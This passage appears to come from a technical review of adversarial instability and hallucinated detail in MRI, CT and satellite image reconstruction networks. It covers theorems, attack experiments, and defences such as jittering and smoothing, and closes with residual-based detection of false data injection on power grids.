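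In a second test, Ohayon and colleagues shrank 1,000 photographs of faces to 32 × 32 pixels, added noise, and restored them with GFPGAN, a deterministic network known for producing realistic faces. They then perturbed the small images by at most 16 grey levels per pixel so that a classifier would label the restored faces female. They evaluated the results with a second classifier that the attack had not used.

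| Restoration network | Classified as female before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GFPGAN, trained for realistic faces | 63.3% | 72.2% |
| RRDB, trained only to minimise pixel error | 59.1% | 56.9% |

The classifier labelled 61.2% of the original photographs as female. GFPGAN had added makeup and jewellery to some faces, and those faces looked as natural as the unattacked ones. RRDB's blurrier faces hardly changed. Both networks had the same training data and degradations, so this comparison is better controlled than the one between 14 published networks, but it covers only two.

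The theorem doesn't apply to methods that choose at random. In the example, a sampler could pick the ratio by coin toss and divide the reading accordingly. Each choice has an L of only 0.79, and the outputs are realistic and fit the reading exactly. At a reading of 4, however, the sampler is wrong by 2.83 half the time, so its mean squared error is 4, compared with 2 for always answering (2,2).

Random sampling therefore removes the forced instability but not the uncertainty. It lets a user see the uncertainty by drawing several samples and checking whether they disagree, provided the sampler covers all the possibilities. The evidence on DPS showed that practical diffusion samplers may not. Ohayon and colleagues also obtained varied outputs from a deterministic network by searching for slightly different inputs that gave very different faces.

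### Feasible sets and kernel size

Iagaru and colleagues bound the size of the error instead of the sensitivity. They start from a set of plausible signals and a limit on the noise. The *feasible set* of a measurement contains every plausible signal that could have produced it with noise within that limit. The set's diameter is the largest distance between two of its members, and the *worst-case kernel size* is the largest diameter over all possible measurements.

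Suppose the only plausible signals are (3,1), (1.05, 3.05) and (6,2), and the noise is always below 0.1. A reading of 4.05 could come from either of the first two, so its feasible set has a diameter of 2.83. A reading of 8 can come only from (6,2), so its feasible set has a diameter of zero. The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter, 2.83.

Any output a method returns for the reading 4.05 is at least 1.41 from one of the two candidates. In general, the worst-case error of any method is at least half the worst-case kernel size, regardless of how the method was trained or whether it is stable.

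The error also has an upper bound when a method is consistent to within the noise limit and realistic, meaning that every output belongs to the set of plausible signals. The output and the truth then lie in the same feasible set, so the error cannot exceed that set's diameter. In the example, such a method has an error of either zero or 2.83 for a reading of 4.05.

The error can exceed the ceiling if either the patient's anatomy or the reconstruction lies outside the set of plausible signals. Iagaru and colleagues acknowledge that no general method is yet guaranteed to recognise reconstructions outside the set.

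They also give an exact condition for false detail. They count d as a hallucination of size η on x if, for every noise vector in some stated set, the output is within η of x + d and at least η from x. It must also equal x + d for at least one of those vectors. Theorem 3.2 states that, for a realistic and consistent method and η up to half the length of d, this happens exactly when the method reconstructs x + d to within η under the corresponding noise, and perfectly at least once.

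The condition follows from describing one input in two ways. A reading of 4.05 can come from (3, 1) with noise of 0.05 or from (1.05, 3.05) with noise of −0.05. If the method returns (1.05, 3.05), its output is perfectly accurate under the second description and a hallucination under the first. The theorem is useful in practice because part of the condition does not involve the true signal. A tester can take a reconstruction, simulate noisy measurements of it, and run the method again. If the method keeps returning the same image, and a plausible image without a particular detail also fits the original measurements, that detail could be false.

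Theorem 3.6 shows that small false details are unavoidable for realistic methods that either are consistent and return tightly grouped outputs, or return outputs that barely change when the noise does. Every deterministic consistent method meets the first condition. For any measurement whose feasible set has a diameter above zero, some signal in that set and some noise will make the method hallucinate at every size below half the diameter. These details are small only relative to the diameter, and half the diameter may be a whole lesion. The theorem does not establish how probable that signal is, and a feasible set can contain both a common anatomy and one that almost nobody has.

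The two groups disagree about the value of training with noise. Gottschling and colleagues expect training for stability to reduce both instabilities and hallucinations, while Iagaru and colleagues argue that it protects against hallucinations only by making the method less accurate. Both can be right about different cases. Training with noise can remove false detail that appears only after a small perturbation, but no stability test detects a false detail that the network produces consistently, like the Mickey Mouse figure.

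### Measuring the limits on digits, scans and satellite images

Iagaru and colleagues first tested these ideas on handwritten digits, which they blurred and shrank from 28 × 28 to 12 × 12 pixels. They trained one network without noise and two with noise of length 0.3 and 0.6, and left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. No two digits in the full set had identical small versions, so without noise the kernel size was zero. The closest small versions were 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so noise of length 0.3 or 0.6 could make different digits indistinguishable.

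On the first 100 test images, the network trained without noise produced no hallucinations, even for the digits missing from its training. The network trained with noise of 0.3 produced some, and the one trained with 0.6 produced more and worse ones. In one case it turned a 4 into a 9. Its reconstructions fitted the small image within the noise limit, and it kept drawing a 9 when given 50 noisy versions of its own output. The missing digits probably contributed, since the network had seen many 9s and no 4s. A hospital's training data could lack a rare condition in the same way.

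The MRI experiment used more than 16,500 brain slices with a simulated single coil and eightfold acceleration. A search for two real slices whose measurements matched to within the noise found none. Pairs were therefore constructed by cutting a detail from one scan, keeping only its null-space component, and blending that into another scan.

Blood vessels, a replaced ventricle and a pineal cyst all survived this treatment and looked realistic. A U-Net, a standard reconstruction network, returned nearly the same image with or without the detail, so it would have missed the cyst. A larger mass did not survive, because much of it lay in the measured part, which left a null-space component that looked quite different. A consistent method could not have invented or removed that mass without changing the residual. Realism was judged by visual inspection, and the whole argument depends on the altered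 scans being plausible.

One of these false reconstructions was also very stable. Iagaru and colleagues treated the altered scan as the truth and added noise to its measurements ten times. Within the altered region, the U-Net's outputs stayed within 0.000013 per pixel of its first reconstruction. The error there was about 0.00125, some 94 times larger, so repeating the scan would have given a radiologist false confidence.

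The comparison with the theoretical floor used 1,686 pairs of images, left from 2,000 generated by exchanging ventricles after unsuitable pairs were excluded. The floor for the worst error on a pair is half the distance between its two images. The network's worst error was usually of the same order, though seldom as low. Reaching the floor would require the network to output the average of the two images, and it typically produced something that matched neither.

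Errors matched the theoretical minimum more closely in a test on satellite images, where the task was to sharpen Sentinel-2 pictures from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5. With only 179 image pairs, no two whole images would share measurements, so Iagaru and colleagues divided them into more than 160,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Many patches had nearly the same coarse version as another. A diffusion model's errors reached the theoretical minimum, which suggests that its output lay near the middle of the feasible set rather than close to one sharp alternative.

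The diameters are estimated from the examples in the data, so the estimates may be too small but not too large. Half an estimated diameter is still a valid lower bound on the error, because two known examples already conflict. Errors can exceed the full estimated diameter, as some did in both the MRI and the satellite tests.

### More measurements or a narrower class

All of these bounds depend on different plausible signals having similar measurements. If a second sensor reads the full difference between the two numbers, (3,1) and (1.05, 3.05) produce readings 4 apart instead of 0.1, and the lower bound on L falls from 28 to 0.71. A sensor that reads a hundredth of the difference lowers it only to 26. Reducing the noise also helps. In the example with three plausible signals, lowering the noise limit from 0.1 to 0.04 ensures that no reading fits two of them, so the worst-case kernel size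 drops to zero.

Narrowing the class has the same effect without new hardware. If every patient has a ratio of 3:1, a single reading is enough. A search of 16,500 slices found no matching pair, which suggests that real brains conflict less often than one might expect from a null space of 49,152 dimensions. But this is weak evidence about rare disease, because such a collection includes very little of it, and the pasted cyst shows that plausible conflicts exist. A narrower class protects patients only if it describes them and not just the training data.

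Compressed sensing, the theory behind the classical sparsity methods, states exactly what a narrower class has to achieve. Write an image as a list c of wavelet coefficients and let B be the forward model acting on that list. The *robust null space property* requires that, for every list c and every set S of at most s coefficients,

‖c_S‖₂ ≤ (ρ/√s)‖c_rest‖₁ + γ‖Bc‖₂,

with ρ below 1 and some fixed γ. Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, ‖·‖₂ is the usual length, c_S contains the coefficients in S, and c_rest contains the others. A change that the sensors barely register must therefore be spread over many coefficients. Two images with few coefficients each cannot differ by such a change.

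In a small example, two sensors measure three unknowns. One sensor reads the sum of the first and third unknowns, and the other reads the sum of the second and third. If the truth is (0, 0, 4), both sensors read 4, and every exact fit has the form (t, t, 4 − t). The classical method picks the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is (0, 0, 4). If an attacker raises the first reading to 4.1, the answer becomes (0.1, 0, 4), a shift of only 0.1. The forward model still has a null space, but two different signals with one non-zero entry each never differ by a vector in it.

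Under the property, the error is at most a constant C₁ times a measure of how far the image is from having only s nonzero coefficients, plus C₂ times the noise limit. Gottschling and colleagues use this bound to show that the signal x in their Theorem 4.5 and x″, the method's output for the second measurement, are at most (C₁ + C₂ + 1)η apart. The lower bound on L then never exceeds C₁ + C₂ − 1, however small η becomes, so accuracy on sparse images no longer forces instability.

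This protection also has limits. If the truth is (4,4,0), both sensors again read 4, and the method returns (0,0,4) with a residual of zero. Gottschling and colleagues do not count such an error as a hallucination, because nobody expected the method to recover a signal outside its class. They add that sparsity methods usually fail with recognisable wavelet artifacts instead of convincing anatomy, which matters more to a patient than how the error is classified. The property also guarantees little if its constants are large, which may partly explain why attacks on classical MRI methods have succeeded.

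A stable and accurate network can exist even when no algorithm can find it. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, prove this for some well-conditioned problems, even if the algorithm can make random choices. For any whole number K above 2, they construct cases in which networks accurate to K digits exist but no training algorithm finds one with a probability above one half. An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but only with arbitrarily many training examples. With a limited number it can reach K − 2, which is only one correct digit when K = 3. The theorem doesn't show that MRI is one of these cases.

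Colbrook and colleagues also give conditions under which the computation succeeds. Their *fast iterative restarted networks*, or FIRENETs, are unrolled networks that copy a sparse recovery algorithm and restart it as the answer improves. They prove that FIRENETs are stable and that the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy, so each extra digit needs about the same number of layers. The proof relies on sparsity conditions similar to the robust null space property. A FIRENET that solves the three-number example would therefore also return approximately (0,0,4) when the truth is (4,4,0).

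## Attack experiments on networks that contain the forward model

The theorems do not establish how severely trained networks fail in practice, or whether data-fidelity steps make them harder to attack. Experiments since 2019 have addressed both questions, but their results at first seem to contradict each other.

### The first attacks on six networks

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks for MRI and CT. A journal version followed in 2020. Their attack searches for a change r to the image that maximises

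½‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²,

where f is the network. The first term rewards a large change in the output and the second penalises a large r. The search starts from a small random r, follows the gradient and stops after a chosen number of iterations.

Two more tests involved no attacker. One added card symbols or lettering to the image and checked whether the reconstruction showed them. The other varied the number of measurements without retraining the network.

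| Network | Where the forward model enters | Tiny perturbations | Added symbols | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP (MRI) | Nowhere | Severe artifacts | Recovered | Not applicable |
| DAGAN (MRI) | Starting image and training loss | Not shown | Blurred | Worse |
| Deep MRI | Exact correction, five times | Severe artifacts | Recovered | Better |
| MRI-VN | Gradient step, ten times | Severe artifacts | Partly lost | No gain |
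| Med 50 (CT) | Starting image | Clear artifacts | Not shown | Worse |
| Ell 50 (CT) | Starting image | Not shown | Lost | Worse |

Only Deep MRI and MRI-VN contain data-fidelity steps, and perturbations that were barely visible in the image ruined the output of both. Deep MRI failed even though its last step corrects the output to match the measurements it received exactly. At the recorded frequencies, its output can therefore change only by the perturbation itself, so the large artifacts must lie almost entirely at the frequencies the scanner skipped, about two thirds of the total.

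The data-fidelity steps seem to have helped when the number of measurements changed, since the three networks that got worse with more data all lack them. Comparing six networks that differ in many other ways can't prove this, but it is plausible because a data-fidelity step uses every extra measurement directly, whereas a network that receives only a starting image has to deal with artifacts unlike those in its training.

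As a baseline, Antun and colleagues used sparse regularisation, with wavelets for the 15-coil scans and a mixture of total variation and shearlets (a directional relative of wavelets) for the others. These methods still gave accurate reconstructions under the perturbations computed for the networks, so the perturbed measurements contained enough information for a good image. But this test could not show whether perturbations designed against the sparse methods would harm them. Nobody can rank the six networks from this experiment, because the results are mostly pictures and the penalty on r does not fix the size of the attack.

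### Attacks tailored to classical methods

In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Genzel, Macdonald and März trained more than 25 networks and compared them with a classical method, total-variation (TV) minimisation, under equally strong attacks. TV minimisation looks for the image with the lowest total variation that fits the measurements to within the noise.

Their attack perturbs the measurements directly, searching for the e that maximises the reconstruction error ‖G(Ax + e) − x‖ while keeping ‖e‖ below a fixed limit. It keeps the worst result from several random starts. TV minimisation has no simple formula to differentiate, so they treated the steps of its iterative solver as network layers and computed the gradient through them.

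Their two most relevant networks are UNet, which makes a rough image from the measurements and cleans it up in one pass through a U-Net, and ItNet, which alternates a U-Net with a gradient step on the data-fidelity term. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the length of the true signal, and the attack size as a percentage of the length of the clean measurements.

| Test | Attack size | TV minimisation | UNet | ItNet |
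|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant signals | None | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| | 6% | 17.2 | 18.3 | 16.4 |
| Handwritten digits | None | 15.3 | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| | 10% | 50.9 | 25.1 | 18.1 |
| Simulated MRI of ellipses | None | 0.4 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| | 8% | 20.7 | 20.4 | 19.0 |
| Knee scans, simulated single coil | None | 8.4 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| | 2.5% | 13.0 | 9.8 | 9.2 |

ItNet had the lowest error under the largest attack in every test. UNet did slightly worse than TV minimisation on the piecewise constant signals, which suit TV perfectly, and as well or better in the other tests. Genzel and colleagues also gave TV an advantage in the first three tests by adjusting its settings to the noise level.

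Random noise of the same size did far less damage than the attack. On the ellipses, 8% Gaussian noise gave an error of 2.5% for ItNet and 5.5% for TV minimisation, compared with 19.0% and 20.7% under attack. A large gap between typical and worst-case noise therefore also occurs in methods that are not neural networks.

The strongest attacks on the ellipse networks produced false ellipses. The same ellipses appeared when Genzel and colleagues applied TV minimisation to the measurements perturbed to attack ItNet. They conclude that the attack had added real ellipse features to the measurements. If so, a data-fidelity step cannot remove the ellipses, because an output without them would not fit the perturbed measurements.

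A robust reconstruction method also does not protect later processing of the image. In another experiment, Genzel and colleagues fed reconstructed digits to an image classifier and attacked the combined system by perturbing the measurements. Accuracy was nearly perfect for small perturbations but fell to zero for larger ones, whether the images were reconstructed by a network or by TV minimisation. People could still read the digits that the classifier got wrong.

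Darestani and colleagues made a similar comparison on real 15-coil knee scans at fourfold acceleration. They attacked four methods on ten images, with perturbations up to 8% of the length of the k-space data:

- a U-Net
- VarNet, an unrolled network with data-consistency steps
- ConvDecoder, an untrained network fitted to each scan
- classical reconstruction with a wavelet prior

For the last two, they let the perturbation z and the image x evolve together, minimising

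½‖Ax − (Ax* + z)‖² + λR(x) − β‖x − x*‖²,

where x* is the true image and R is the penalty of the classical method (for ConvDecoder, the network's own fitting loss replaces the first two terms). The last term rewards images far from the truth, so the search finds perturbed measurements that a wrong image fits well. They then discarded x and ran the real method on the perturbed measurements.

Each of the four methods failed under perturbations made for it. Perturbations made for the U-Net only mildly affected the wavelet method, as Antun and colleagues had found with their networks, but those made for the wavelet method also only mildly affected the U-Net. Replacing the wavelets with other common transforms made no real difference.

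ConvDecoder looked slightly more robust than the U-Net and the wavelet method, and VarNet slightly less. Darestani and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking. Each attack may not find the worst perturbation, so a method can look more robust than it is. Still, the data-consistency steps gave VarNet no visible advantage. The review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* likewise cites a finding that simple variational networks are as sensitive to perturbations as U-Nets.

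### Sources of the disagreement

Much of the disagreement comes from the baselines. Antun and colleagues concluded that sparse methods are stable after testing them only with perturbations made for networks. Darestani and colleagues got the same result with such perturbations, but the sparse method failed too when they attacked it directly. Both results can be correct, but only the direct attack allows a comparison of worst cases.

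Genzel and colleagues attribute their networks' robustness to *jittering*, which means adding fresh random noise to the measurements during training. They varied the noise level from example to example, from zero up to a maximum. To test the effect, they trained ItNet on digits with and without jittering. Without it, the error on the digit they show rose sharply at about 15% adversarial noise, even though this version had the same data-fidelity steps. A CT network trained without jittering also did clearly worse under a 1% attack.

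Jittering matters in MRI because the usual way of preparing training data hides the noise. Researchers start from a complete, noisy scan, compute the target image from all of it, and delete some frequencies to create the network's input. The target and the input then contain the same noise. In the two-number example, suppose noise raises the reading from 4 to 4.1. The numbers in the training target also add up to 4.1, so the network learns to treat readings as exact. Genzel and colleagues compare this to an "inverse crime", the field's term for testing a method on simulated data that is too clean.

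They suspect that the networks in the earlier study were trained without noise. But Antun and colleagues report that AUTOMAP was trained with added white noise, and it still failed badly. Jittering, which means adding noise during training, may work only if there is enough noise, and it may not be the whole explanation.

The choice of frequencies also matters. Genzel and colleagues mostly used radial lines through the centre of k-space, which cover every direction. When they switched to the parallel vertical lines of the original fastMRI challenge, a public competition in knee reconstruction, the attacks produced line-shaped artifacts in both a network and TV minimisation, even though the parallel lines kept 23% of the data and the radial lines only 17%. Parallel lines leave some image patterns close to the null space, where they are easier to attack. Deep MRI and MRI-VN, the networks with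 data-fidelity steps in the earlier study, also used parallel lines.

Even the claim that a classical method is "provably robust" depends on how one measures the damage. Auras and colleagues point out that methods with a convex penalty R have guarantees for data consistency and for the *symmetric Bregman distance*, which for two images u and v is

⟨∇R(u) − ∇R(v), u − v⟩.

Suppose the two numbers are neighbouring pixels, so that the total variation is |x₁ − x₂|. Its gradient is (1,−1) at both (3,1) and (4,0), so the Bregman distance between them is zero, although they are 1.41 apart. A method could therefore satisfy its guarantee and still change the contrast between the two pixels. Attack experiments usually report ordinary distance, which such a guarantee does not limit.

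### A false line in knee and brain scans

Attacks that maximise the overall error often produce images that a radiologist would reject. Buğday and colleagues instead aimed for a specific false detail in an otherwise unchanged image. They ran the network on clean data, drew a short white line in the middle of its output and used the result as the target. The attack minimises the sum of two terms:

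- the mean squared difference from the target, within the region of the line
- the mean squared difference from the clean output, everywhere else

The attack takes 150 steps. Each step moves every entry of the perturbation by 10⁻⁷ in the direction that lowers the sum, and no entry may exceed 10⁻⁶. The perturbation changes only the real part of the k-space data, which was enough for the experiment. The attack needs no true image, and the same procedure could insert anything someone can draw or copy, such as a tear from another patient's scan.

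The experiments tested pretrained U-Net and VarNet models on the fastMRI data. The table compares clean and attacked versions of the same scan. "Input" refers to the zero-filled images and "output" to the reconstructions. NRMSE is the root mean squared difference after normalisation, so lower is better. SSIM is the structural similarity index.

| Data | Network | Input PSNR | Output PSNR | Output NRMSE | Output SSIM |
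|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-coil knee | UNet | 55.6 | 34.2 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| Multi-coil knee | UNet | 50.4 | 28.5 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Multi-coil knee | VarNet | 50.7 | 31.7 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Multi-coil brain | UNet | 61.7 | 26.0 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Multi-coil brain | VarNet | 60.1 | 41.7 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

The inputs look identical, but the outputs differ far more. In the examples, the knee joint changed shape and false folds appeared in the brains, often well outside the region of the line.

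These side effects raise doubts about how often the attack produced the intended line, although the experiment shows convincingly that tiny perturbations distort the outputs. Buğday and colleagues take the final value of the sum, almost always around 10⁻⁸ or less, as a sign of success. A mean squared difference of 10⁻⁸ is a typical error of 10⁻⁴ per pixel, but an output PSNR of 26 dB means a typical error of about 5% of the brightest pixel. Both can hold only if the brightest pixel is about 0.002 or less, and on that scale a mean squared difference of 10⁻⁸ is not negligible.

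On brain images, VarNet's output changed much less than UNet's. Its PSNR was 15.7 dB higher, which corresponds to an error about six times smaller relative to the brightest pixel. On multi-coil knee images, VarNet's PSNR was only 3.2 dB higher, and its NRMSE was worse. The two measures can disagree because PSNR divides the error by the brightest pixel, while NRMSE usually divides it by the overall brightness of the image. A few very bright pixels in VarNet's knee images would be enough to give it the better PSNR but the worse NRMSE.

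The multi-coil images also seemed more vulnerable than the single-coil ones. Buğday and colleagues suggest that this is because the attack can spread its changes over the coils. The attack can also be larger overall, because the limit applies to each entry and more coils mean more entries. With 15 coils instead of one, the Euclidean norm of the perturbation can be almost four times as large.

They then tried to detect the attacks by comparing each network's output with a total-variation reconstruction of the same data. A larger disagreement on attacked scans would have given a hospital a warning sign. With one unreliable exception, the disagreement scores for clean and attacked scans overlapped almost completely, even though the attack was not designed to avoid this check.

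### Isolating the effect of the data-fidelity steps

VarNet's better results on brains could have causes other than its forward model. VarNet also estimates the coil sensitivities and refines the image in several stages, while the U-Net cleans up a single image. Any of these differences could change its sensitivity to perturbations. The attack may also work less well on one network than on the other, since 150 steps of a fixed size need not suit both. In addition, each network's attacked output is compared with its own clean output, so a network that always produces the same wrong image would score perfectly. Darestani and colleagues found VarNet slightly less robust than the U-Net on knees, which is another reason not to generalise from the brain results.

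A controlled test would remove only the data-fidelity steps. The closest comparison is between UNet and ItNet, because Genzel and colleagues built both around the same U-Net design, trained them with jittering and attacked them in the same way. They conclude that encouraging data consistency may improve both accuracy and robustness. ItNet's total error supports this, but much of its advantage existed before the attack. Subtracting the clean error from the error under the largest attack gives the following increases, in percentage points.

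| Test | UNet | ItNet |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant signals | 15.7 | 16.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 15.3 | 15.6 |
| Simulated MRI of ellipses | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Knee scans | 1.7 | 2.1 |

By this measure, the attack did about as much damage with data-fidelity steps as without them. UNet's error was four times ItNet's on clean digits but only 1.4 times ItNet's under the largest attack.

Subtracting the errors is a rough measure because it assumes that the attack pushes the output further in the direction in which it was already wrong. If the attack pushes at right angles to the existing error, the squared errors have to be subtracted. The estimated effect on digits is then 23.1 for UNet and 17.9 for ItNet, which favours the data-fidelity steps, but on knees it is 5.5 and 5.9, which does not. The published averages are not enough to determine which calculation is more accurate.

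ItNet also runs its U-Net several times, so even this comparison changes more than the forward model. Retraining ItNet with the size of every data-fidelity step fixed at zero would be a cleaner test. The evidence supports a benefit for accuracy more strongly than a benefit for robustness. Zhang and colleagues passed an attack through the units of an unrolled network one at a time, and their results even suggest that data-fidelity steps can contribute to the network's vulnerability in multi-coil MRI.

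The jittering experiment is better controlled because it changes only the training noise. It also gives a clearer result, since the same architecture with the same data-fidelity steps can be stable or unstable depending on how it was trained.

### Hybrid reconstruction

*Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) describes ACID, a method that combines a trained network with the forward model, a classical sparsity prior and repeated correction of the residual. The paper reports that ACID overcame the instabilities of the networks that Antun and colleagues had attacked, and produced better images than the sparse methods in their study.

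The paper attributes this success to *kernel awareness*, meaning that the method accounts for the null space. According to the paper, the sparsity constraint and the repeated corrections both contribute. Any protection in the null space probably comes from the sparsity constraint, as in the earlier example with three unknowns and two sensors.

ACID's results therefore support the combination, not the forward model alone. The paper also calls for a theoretical analysis of whether the iteration converges. Without one, the evidence for ACID's stability is only experimental.

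### Training for robustness

The effect of jittering is easy to calculate for a linear method. Suppose A scales a pattern by s, and the method estimates the pattern by multiplying its reading by a gain b. If the pattern has an average squared size of 1 and the training noise has variance σ², the expected squared error is

(1 − bs)² + b²σ².

The first term is the error on clean data and the second is the amplified noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives

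b = s/(s² + σ²),

which is the gain of a penalty step with λ = σ². Training with noise thus teaches a linear method the same compromise that a designer could build in by hand. For the sensor that reads a hundredth of the difference, s is about 0.014. Training without noise gives a gain of 71, while noise with σ = 0.02 reduces it to 24. An attack on that sensor then does a third of the damage, but the method also recovers only a third of a genuine difference. The gain for the well-measured sum hardly changes.

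Adversarial training replaces the random noise with attacks. Raj and colleagues train a second network to produce the most harmful perturbations while the reconstruction network learns to resist them, which makes training a min-max problem. For linear methods, they prove that the solution also limits the gain on weakly measured patterns. An attack of fixed length does the most damage along the pattern with the largest gain, so adversarial training concentrates on reducing that gain, while random noise affects every pattern.

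Both calculations concern patterns that the scanner measures at least weakly. In the null space, training with perturbed measurements can make a network's output steadier, but it cannot remove false detail that the network produces consistently, such as the Mickey Mouse figure.

Buğday and colleagues also suggest smoothing as a defence, which means averaging the network's outputs over many copies of the input, each with different random noise. Suppose a network returns (3,1) for readings below 4.005 and (1,3) for readings above it, so that a tiny change can swap the two numbers. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 turns the jump into a slope of at most about 11. But at a reading of 4 the network now returns roughly (2.04, 1.96), which is stable but nearly as wrong as splitting the reading equally. This loss of accuracy is expected from the trade-off between accuracy and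 stability.

In an unrolled network, a designer can apply these ideas at every repetition instead of only at the input. Smoothed unrolling (SMUG) averages the learned denoiser's output in each repetition, and SGD jittering adds noise at each repetition during training. Limiting a perturbation's growth at each pass makes sense because it passes through the learned component many times. Averaging adds computation, since ten noisy copies at each of ten repetitions require a hundred runs of the denoiser.

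A designer can also restrict the learned component itself. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* cites work that improved robustness by requiring the learned part to be convex or monotone. A map F is monotone if

⟨F(u) − F(v), u − v⟩ ≥ 0

for every pair of images u and v. The gradient of a convex penalty always has this property, and a strict version of it is enough for the stability argument for learned convex penalties to carry over to networks that are not the gradient of anything. Like convexity, this requirement limits what the network can learn. The review also reports that a more recent method imposes the constraint only near realistic images and gains robustness without losing image quality. The stability argument then holds only while the iteration stays near such images, and an attacker has every reason to push it elsewhere.

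## Detecting and undoing attacks with the forward model

A hospital could compute the residual of every reconstruction and reject any image whose residual is too large. This test would miss most attacks on a network with data-fidelity steps, because the output still fits the altered readings. For example, if an attacker raises the reading for (3,1) to 4.1, a network that nearly swaps the two numbers can return (1.025, 3.075) with a residual of zero.

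The test can catch more false data when there are more sensors than unknowns, because altered readings may then contradict each other. Electricity grids have this redundancy, but an informed attacker can still get past the test.

### The residual test on an electricity grid

Grid operators use meters on power lines and in substations to estimate the state of the grid, such as the voltage angle at each junction, or *bus*. In the simplest model,

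z = Hs + e,

where z contains the readings, s is the unknown state, e is noise and H is the forward model, which depends on the grid's layout and the properties of its lines. H has no null space, and the method has no learned component. The operator computes the state ŝ that fits the readings best by least squares and raises an alarm if ‖z − Hŝ‖ exceeds a threshold.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, expanding a paper from 2009, showed that an attacker who knows H can choose any error c and add a = Hc to the readings. Since

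z + Hc = H(s + c) + e,

these are the readings the grid would have produced in the state s + c. The estimate therefore moves to ŝ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(ŝ + c) = z − Hŝ,

which is the same as before the attack.

Suppose three meters measure the same quantity, so H is a column of three ones and the best fit is the average reading. The true value is 10 and the alarm threshold is 0.5.

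| Attack | Readings | Estimate | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.14 |
| Add 5 to one meter | 15.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 11.7 | 4.21 |
| Add 5 to two meters | 15.1, 14.9, 10.0 | 13.3 | 4.08 |
| Add 5 to all three | 15.1, 14.9, 15.0 | 15.0 | 0.14 |

An attack leaves the residual exactly as it was only if it adds Hc = (c, c, c) to the readings. If the operator protects the third meter, c must be zero, so no such attack is possible. The attacker can still make changes small enough to fall within the tolerance for noise. If the readings are otherwise perfect, adding d to the two unprotected meters gives a residual of 0.82d and moves the estimate by 0.67d. A threshold of 0.5 therefore allows d to reach 0.61, which moves the estimate by 0.41, whereas an attacker who can change all three meters can move it by any amount.

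An alarm also doesn't show which meter is wrong. When the attacker adds 5 to two meters, the untampered one has the largest residual. Liu and colleagues describe some early methods that respond to an alarm by deleting the reading with the largest residual and estimating again. Here they would delete the correct reading, 10.0, and return 15. The operator has to know which meter is protected and give it priority.

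In a real grid, each part of the state affects only a few nearby meters, so an attacker may need to tamper with only a few. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters. In most cases, 10 meters were enough to insert a chosen error into one chosen state variable. If the attacker would accept any error, an ordinary PC took about 0.1 seconds to find an attack that needed at most four meters.

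Such attacks are hard to carry out. The attacker needs the current H, which changes with maintenance and equipment failures, and has to alter readings from meters that are often physically protected. The linear model also becomes inaccurate for large grids. With a non-linear forward model h, the attacker adds h(ŝ + c) − h(ŝ) instead, which requires knowing the estimated state as well as the grid.

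### Defences that change the grid

Power grid operators can protect selected meters with tamper-proof hardware and encryption, or use more advanced sensors to verify parts of the grid's state independently. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) notes that these measures are expensive. A neural network trained to recognise attacked readings costs less, but an attacker can perturb the readings further so that the network misses the attack and the readings still pass the residual test.

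*Moving target defence* changes the forward model. Devices on some transmission lines adjust the lines' reactance (how strongly they oppose alternating current), which replaces H with a new H′. An attack built from the old H usually does not have the form H′c, so it leaves a residual. In the three-meter example, suppose the operator makes the third meter read 1.2 times the quantity. An attacker who doesn't know this and adds 5 to all three readings causes a residual of 0.76, which triggers the alarm. If the factor were only 1.05, the residual would be 0.20 and would not trigger the alarm.

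Larger changes therefore detect more attacks but make the grid more expensive to run. Chen and colleagues reduce the size of the change needed by adding a pool of neural detectors, trained on different data and updated over time. In simulations of attacks designed to fool both the residual test and a neural detector, the pool alone reached up to 94.2% detection accuracy, and over 99% when combined with moderate changes to the lines.

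An attacker may also learn the new H′ if the operator keeps using similar settings. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, train a diffusion model to propose many different plans for the same operating conditions. The model chooses which lines to change, then by how much, and then refines the changes together. Training gives more weight to plans that expose attacks at low cost. In simulations of grids with 118 and 300 buses, the method needed about a tenth of the computing time of earlier methods during operation. But its measure of how well a plan exposes attacks assumes that the attacker still uses the old H. An attacker who knows H′ can add H′c, and the residual test will again miss the attack.

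### Cyclic measurement consistency

An MRI scanner could also change its forward model by recording different frequencies, but this takes more scan time, and the patient may already have left. Saberi and colleagues simulate the new measurements instead. Their method relies on their finding that an attack on a network with data-fidelity steps mainly corrupts the frequencies the scanner skipped. It checks an image as follows:

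1. Reconstruct an image from the received data.
2. Compute what the scanner would have recorded from that image with a different sampling pattern, and add a little noise.
3. Run the same network on these simulated data.
4. Compute what the new image predicts at the frequencies the scanner originally recorded, and compare this with the received data.

If the two agree, the image has *cyclic measurement consistency*. The simulated patterns keep the original acceleration and the 24 lines at the centre of k-space but shift the other lines. At fourfold acceleration, the three possible shifts together cover every line the scanner skipped.

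In the two-number example, suppose the simulated sensor reads the first number minus the second. Given a clean reading of 4, the network that has learned a ratio of three to one returns (3,1), so the simulated sensor reads 2. Given this difference, the network again returns (3,1), whose sum matches the original reading.

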